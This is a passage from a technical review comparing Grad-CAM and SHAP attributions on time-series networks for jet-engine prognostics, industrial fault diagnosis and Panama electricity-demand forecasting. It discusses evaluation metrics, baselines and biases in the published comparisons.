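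A curve over time and a ranking of channels also don't show which channel mattered at which moment. Suppose a gesture detector relies on the accelerometer in the first half of the window and equally on the gyroscope in the second half. The curve is then flat and the channels tie. A detector that relies on the two sensors in the reverse order gives the same curve and ranking. Multiplying the time scores by the channel scores doesn't help, because all four combinations of half and channel get the same value.

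Grad-CAM and SHAP can also use different references. The Grad-CAM curve may therefore peak at a moment that is strong in every recording, while the SHAP channel ranking reflects what is unusual about the recording being explained. A reader who combines the two could conclude that the top channel mattered at the peak, which neither method supports.

Earlier studies have used both methods on the same signals. *EXGnet* (2025) cites an ECG study by Ayano and colleagues that used SHAP with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, and Singh and Sharma's comparison of four methods, including Grad-CAM and SHAP. Tempel and colleagues propose merging Grad-CAM and SHAP into a single score, but they did not test one. The EEG study of depression tested its network by removing the recurrent and attention layers in turn, but its results include no perturbation test of the heat map or the channel ranking.

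Such a test would be simple to run. An engineer could replace the readings from SHAP's top channels at Grad-CAM's top moments, then separately replace the same number of readings chosen by SHAP alone. If replacing SHAP's choices lowers the score more, the pairing has lost information about which channel mattered when. TimeSHAP is a single-method alternative that scores the places where important moments and channels cross.

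## Comparisons on engine and electricity data

Studies of networks that predict a quantity instead of a class have also reached mixed results. Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023), in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, compared five methods, including Grad-CAM and SHAP, on a network that predicts when a jet engine will fail, and judged Grad-CAM the most robust. Van Zyl and colleagues (2024) used Grad-CAM and SHAP to choose variables for forecasting electricity demand, and found SHAP better at identifying the variables the forecast did not need. Both results depend heavily on how the researchers set up the methods and tests.

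### Remaining life of simulated jet engines

The engine data come from a NASA simulator that models engines running from a healthy state to failure. Each window has 20 series, such as fuel flow, fan speed and temperatures, over 160 time steps. Solís-Martín and colleagues explained a convolutional network's predictions for 256 test windows with Grad-CAM, SHAP, LIME, plain gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. For SHAP and LIME, they grouped neighbouring time steps into segments and tried five replacements for a segment's values: zeros, ones, the segment's own mean and two kinds of random noise. This gave 13 versions of the five methods.

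The table shows Grad-CAM's scores beside those of SHAP with zeros, which was SHAP's best version on stability, selectivity and acumen.

| Measure | What it computes | Grad-CAM | SHAP, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whether identical windows get identical maps | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Separability | Whether different windows get different maps | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stability | Whether similar windows get similar maps | 0.653 | 0.226 |
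| Selectivity | Growth in error after removing top-ranked readings | 0.741 | 0.800 |
| Coherence | Change in error after removing unimportant readings | 0.196 | 0.152 |
| Completeness | Error after that removal, divided by the original error | 0.947 | 1.001 |
| Congruency | Standard deviation of coherence | 0.171 | 0.149 |
| Acumen | How far top-ranked readings fall in the ranking after the test alters them | 0.435 | 0.761 |

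Solís-Martín and colleagues report that Grad-CAM had the highest value on five of the eight measures, including two ties. Seven of the 13 versions scored 1.000 on identity, and 12 did on separability.

Two other measures are coherence and congruency, for which a high value is not necessarily good. Coherence measures how much the error changes when the readings a map marks as unimportant are removed, so it should be close to zero if the map is correct. Grad-CAM had the highest coherence of the 13 versions, which by this reasoning is the worst. It also had the highest congruency, meaning that this change in error varied most from window to window.

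Grad-CAM still has a large lead on stability, which is the rank correlation between the distances between windows and the distances between their maps. A program that returned the window itself as the map, without using the network, would have a stability of exactly 1 and perfect identity and separability. Grad-CAM comes closest to doing this in an early layer, where each activation depends on few readings and the map can resemble a smoothed copy of the signal. The best maps in the study came from the second layer, and stability fell in deeper layers.

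Random variation also lowered SHAP's stability, which was below 0.04 with noise or segment means as replacements. Under the same conditions, SHAP scored 0.000 on identity, meaning that repeated explanations of the same window did not match.

SHAP with zeros did better than Grad-CAM on selectivity and acumen, but both measures may favour it. Selectivity is a perturbation test that sets readings to zero, the same value this version of SHAP uses as its baseline. With the other four replacements, SHAP's selectivity was between 0.581 and 0.692, below Grad-CAM's 0.741, so which method scored higher depended on the replacement.

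Acumen, a metric the researchers introduced, tests whether a map depends on position. It alters the highest-ranked readings, computes a new map and checks whether those readings have dropped to the bottom of the ranking. A score of 0.5 means they rank in the middle on average, so Grad-CAM's 0.435 means they still ranked slightly above the middle. One likely reason is that each activation also depends on neighbouring readings, which may not have changed.

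SHAP with a baseline of zeros has an advantage here, because it assigns no importance to a segment that is already zero. The scores are consistent with this explanation. When the baseline changed from zeros to ones, SHAP's score fell from 0.761 to 0.349 and LIME's fell from 0.753 to 0.069. The two scores with ones are the lowest in the study, although Solís-Martín and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as the worst on acumen.

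### Tuned settings and the choice of layer

These results use a modified version of Grad-CAM. Solís-Martín and colleagues add two terms to the usual weight of each feature map: $\beta$ times the average over time for each channel, and $\sigma$ times the average over channels at each time step.

The first addition helps separate the channels. In the earlier example, a filter responds with 4 on both sensors but only the accelerometer's response matters, and ordinary Grad-CAM gives both channels a score of 2. With $\beta$ = 0.9 and $\sigma$ = 0, the accelerometer's weight becomes 1.4 and its score 5.6, while the other channel keeps a weight of 0.5 and a score of 2.

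The researchers tried 121 combinations of $\beta$ and $\sigma$, each ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and also compared the convolutional layers. They appear to have chosen the best settings on the same 256 windows that they used for the final scores. SHAP had far fewer settings to choose from, so it had fewer chances to score well by luck. A fair comparison would have tuned both methods on windows that were not used for the final scores.

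In the journal version of the study, Solís-Martín and colleagues added networks for bearings and fast-charging batteries. The best settings were different each time:

| Data | Measures on which Grad-CAM scored highest | Best layer | $\beta$ | $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings | 3 of 8 | Third | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Batteries | 4 of 8 | First | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Engines | 5 of 8 | Second | 0.9 | 0.0 |

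These layers differ from the last convolutional layer, the usual choice for images. But the best layer also depends on which measures researchers prioritize. For the engines, stability and selectivity fell with depth while acumen rose, so researchers who cared mainly about acumen would have chosen a deeper layer.

Grad-CAM's final ReLU hides signs of wear because they lower an engine's predicted life. None of the eight measures addresses this more practical problem, although maintenance engineers usually want to see those signs. The negated version of Grad-CAM would show them.

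### Newer tests on industrial sensors

Later work on engines gives another reason not to treat stability as evidence of faithfulness. In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested integrated gradients, occlusion and attention weights on an older NASA dataset of simulated engines. They added slight noise to the windows of 40 engines and compared the maps before and after. In a separate test, they set the highest-ranked 20% of readings to zero and recorded how much the predicted life changed.

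| Method | Rank correlation after adding noise | Change in predicted life, in cycles | Rank correlation after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.98 | 35.8 | 0.63 |
| Occlusion | 0.98 | 35.3 | 0.56 |
| Attention weights | 0.98 | 12.6 | – |

The three methods were equally stable, but removing the readings that attention ranked highest had only about a third of the effect of removing those ranked highest by the other two. Part of this gap may come from the different networks, since the attention weights came from a transformer and the other two methods explained an LSTM. Attention also gave every sensor the same score at a given time step, so its top 20% was six whole time steps out of 30. Grad-CAM on a one-dimensional network would have the same limitation.

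The last column compares the maps of two LSTMs trained from different random seeds. The maps agreed only moderately, so an explanation that barely changes with noise can still change a good deal with retraining. Nguyen and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, and they left out Kernel SHAP because of how much computation it needs. They used a baseline of zeros for integrated gradients. GradientSHAP would approach the same result if its only background were a window of zeros.

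In *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026) compared SHAP with integrated gradients on a simulated chemical plant. An LSTM identified faults from 53 measurements and control signals. For most faults, the two methods highlighted the same variables. When the temperature of the reactor's cooling water changed, for example, both highlighted the reactor temperature, the cooling-water temperature and the cooling valve.

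The methods differed on four faults. When the composition of one feed varied at random, SHAP ranked the compressor's work and the separator's cooling-water temperature highest, while integrated gradients ranked the reactor's cooling-water temperature and valve highest. Gravanis and colleagues suggest that SHAP was more informative because the variables it ranked highest had moved further from normal operation. This tests whether the explanation is plausible, but the network may have relied on variables that moved less. SHAP also gave the temperature of another unit, the stripper, a normalised score of −3.19, which is further from zero than the separator's 2.28, but the researchers do not count it among SHAP's most important variables.

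For vibration signals, whether an explanation highlights times or frequencies can matter more than which method produces it. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out in *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* that maps over time mainly mark moments of impact in machine vibrations, and that these moments often don't identify the fault. They applied SHAP to frequencies instead, using simulated signals with known causes. One fault produced vibrations around 2.5 kHz and another around 3.5 kHz, while every signal contained a component around 1.5 kHz.

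For a signal with the second fault, SHAP credited both the presence of the 3.5 kHz component and the absence of the 2.5 kHz one. Methods that only masked or rescaled parts of the signal missed the absence. SHAP can detect it because it compares the signal with background signals, some of which contain the first fault. Grad-CAM makes no such comparison, and a filter that responds only to the missing component has no activation to score. Chen, Dong and colleagues excluded Grad-CAM because converting a signal to frequencies and back can disrupt gradients.

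Outside simulations, engineers rarely know the correct answer. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) notes that the frequencies in an attribution map sometimes match known fault frequencies, but the map provides no theoretical value to check against, so experts usually judge it by eye. SHAP is still one of the most widely used methods in industrial fault diagnosis, according to a review cited in *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026). The same paper warns that a machine shop may not have the expertise to decide from a SHAP plot whether to replace a tool.

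### Choosing variables for Panama's electricity demand

Van Zyl and colleagues' network forecasts Panama's national electricity demand for the next 24 hours from 168 hours of data on 65 variables. The variables include past demand, weather in three cities, holidays, dates, and transformed copies such as the change from one hour to the next. Each variable has its own convolutional branch without pooling. The researchers trained the network on data from 2015 to 2018, tested it on 2019, and explained the network from the most accurate of ten training runs.

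Grad-CAM ranked the variables in 59 seconds, while DeepSHAP took 5,580 seconds. DeepSHAP compared 100 test windows with a background of 1,000 and produced separate values for each hour of the forecast, about 262,000 values per window. Grad-CAM needed only one forward pass and a partial backward pass per window, and took the gradient of all 24 forecast hours together.

The researchers then retrained the network on fewer and fewer variables, removing the lowest-ranked first. As with ROAR, the results apply to the retrained networks, not the original one. Discarding the lower half of either ranking improved the forecasts. Keeping only the top ten variables from either gave the best forecasts and cut training time to about a tenth.

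Neither ranking was better throughout. Grad-CAM's top ten variables gave the best single result, but with 10 to 33 variables, SHAP's ranking generally gave lower average errors and less variation between training runs. SHAP's ranking also did better with seven variables, while Grad-CAM's did better with three or five.

Good explanations may not account for all of these gains. The study did not test a random ranking, and removing variables at random might also have helped, since many were transformed copies of others. The researchers also used 2019 data both to calculate the SHAP values and to compare the shortened lists, so the improvement could be smaller on data from another year.

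Other researchers use attributions to design variables as well as remove them. *Explainability-Driven Feature Engineering for Mid-Term Electricity Load Forecasting in ERCOT's SCENT Region* (2025) applies SHAP in this way to electricity demand in part of Texas, focusing on peaks. Peaks are rare, so a ranking averaged over all hours could miss a variable that matters only during peaks. Holidays caused a similar problem in Panama.

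### Why SHAP ranked the holiday variable sixth

SHAP ranked the variable for an upcoming holiday sixth overall. With SHAP's ranking, accuracy fell most when the researchers went from seven variables to five, which removed the holiday variable. Yet SHAP ranked that variable first in the forecast for 1 May 2019, a public holiday. The error in the overall ranking therefore seems to come from averaging many forecasts.

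Panama has 22 holidays a year. Suppose a holiday lowers demand by 200 megawatts, independently of everything else. Relative to the average day, the holiday variable's SHAP value is about −188 on a holiday and 12 on any other day, so its mean absolute value over the year is only 23. A temperature variable that moves every forecast by 30 megawatts would rank higher, although its effect is always smaller than that of a holiday.

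Van Zyl and colleagues also suspect that their sample affected the result. A random selection of 100 windows would contain about six holidays on average, but could easily contain three or nine. Several variables also carried information about holidays, including one that gave each holiday its own number, so the network could rely partly on each. Grad-CAM gave more importance to the numbered variable, while SHAP gave more to the one that recorded only whether a day was a holiday.

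Southam, Fan and Li (2026), in *Multistep and Multivariate Time Series Explainability with GradientSHAP*, suggest instead that DeepSHAP's assumptions caused the error, and they chose GradientSHAP for their own wind power forecasts. The result for 1 May counts against this view, because DeepSHAP ranked the holiday variable first on a day when it mattered. Repeating the ranking with GradientSHAP on the same network would test the two explanations.

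A more representative background would not solve the averaging problem either. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) uses 500 background windows chosen to cover all seasons and temperatures, but its ranking still averages absolute SHAP values over the whole test set. Ranking the variables separately for holidays and ordinary days would keep the holiday effect visible.

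### Why Grad-CAM ranked the year second

Grad-CAM had the opposite problem with the year variable, which it ranked too high, in second place. The year was 2019 in almost all of the test data, so it could not explain why demand differed from day to day. But Grad-CAM measures activations from zero, and a constant input can produce the same activation at every hour of every window. Averaging over the test set then gives the year a higher score than variables that matter only occasionally.

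SHAP compared the same windows with a background from all five years, so the year's SHAP value reflected only the difference between 2019 and the other years. With a background from 2019 alone, that value would have been close to zero. Networks retrained without the year lost little accuracy, but the original network may still have used it to set the general level of demand, which was rising. If so, Grad-CAM's ranking describes the original network reasonably well but is a poor guide to which variables to keep.

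Van Zyl and colleagues also changed Grad-CAM by setting negative gradients to zero before averaging. If a feature map has a gradient of 1 at half its positions and −1 at the other half, the ordinary average is 0, but theirs is 0.5. A variable whose effects cancel can therefore look important, while one that only lowers the forecast gets a score of zero. This may be why Grad-CAM spread its scores over many variables on 1 May and gave little weight to the holiday. The researchers cite a study of heating and ventilation systems in which ignoring negative gradients hid certain faults.

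In initial tests without standardised data, Grad-CAM seemed to give the highest scores to the variables with the largest values. Suppose a forecast adds 0.01 times the year to 5 times a holiday variable that is 0 or 1. On a holiday in 2019, multiplying each activation by its gradient gives 20.19 for the year and 5 for the holiday. SHAP with a non-holiday in 2017 as its baseline gives 0.02 and 5. Standardising the year over the five years would turn 2019 into about 1.4 and make the distortion much smaller. In the tests, however, the year still ranked second after standardisation.

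### What could explain the mixed results

The comparisons disagree partly because they use different tests, and several of these tests resemble the calculation of the method that scored higher. The table also includes the earlier comparisons on movement and heartbeat data.

| Study | What the test measures | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Tempel and colleagues, everyday actions | Loss of accuracy after altering weights inside the network | Grad-CAM |
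| Saleh and Tabatabaei | Drop in probability after setting readings to zero | SHAP |
| Suh and colleagues | Overlap with labelled heartbeats | Grad-CAM |
| Suh and colleagues | Drop in probability after replacing readings with a local mean | Nearly equal |
| Solís-Martín and colleagues | Similarity of maps for similar windows | Grad-CAM |
| Solís-Martín and colleagues | Growth in error after setting readings to zero | SHAP with zeros |
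| van Zyl and colleagues | Accuracy after retraining on the top variables | Depends on the number kept |

Grad-CAM scored higher than SHAP in tests that changed the inside of the network or rewarded broad, smooth maps, and lower in tests that set readings to zero. Kernel SHAP's poor result in the tests by Šimić and colleagues is an exception, probably because its estimates were noisy. Solís-Martín and colleagues grouped the readings into segments, so they had fewer values to estimate.

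The studies also used different versions of Grad-CAM and SHAP, so a result for one version may not apply to another. One study tuned extra terms in Grad-CAM and used the second layer, while another discarded negative gradients and used the last layer. For SHAP, the engine study compared segments with zeros, while the electricity study used 1,000 real windows for comparison.

The type of data may also affect the results. Wear changes an engine's readings gradually, so a smooth map can lose little detail. A holiday strongly affects only a few forecasts, so averaging can easily hide its effect. No study in the table varied the data, the test and the version of each method separately, so their results cannot show how much each contributes.

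*GRAIL* (2026) isolates one of these factors by scoring explanations of the same networks under two replacement methods, one that inserts neutral values and one that generates realistic readings. Two of its six datasets come from industrial sensors. It compares several explanation methods, including Kernel SHAP, TimeSHAP and WindowSHAP, but not Grad-CAM. Adding Grad-CAM to such a test would show whether its rank relative to SHAP changes when only the replacement method changes.
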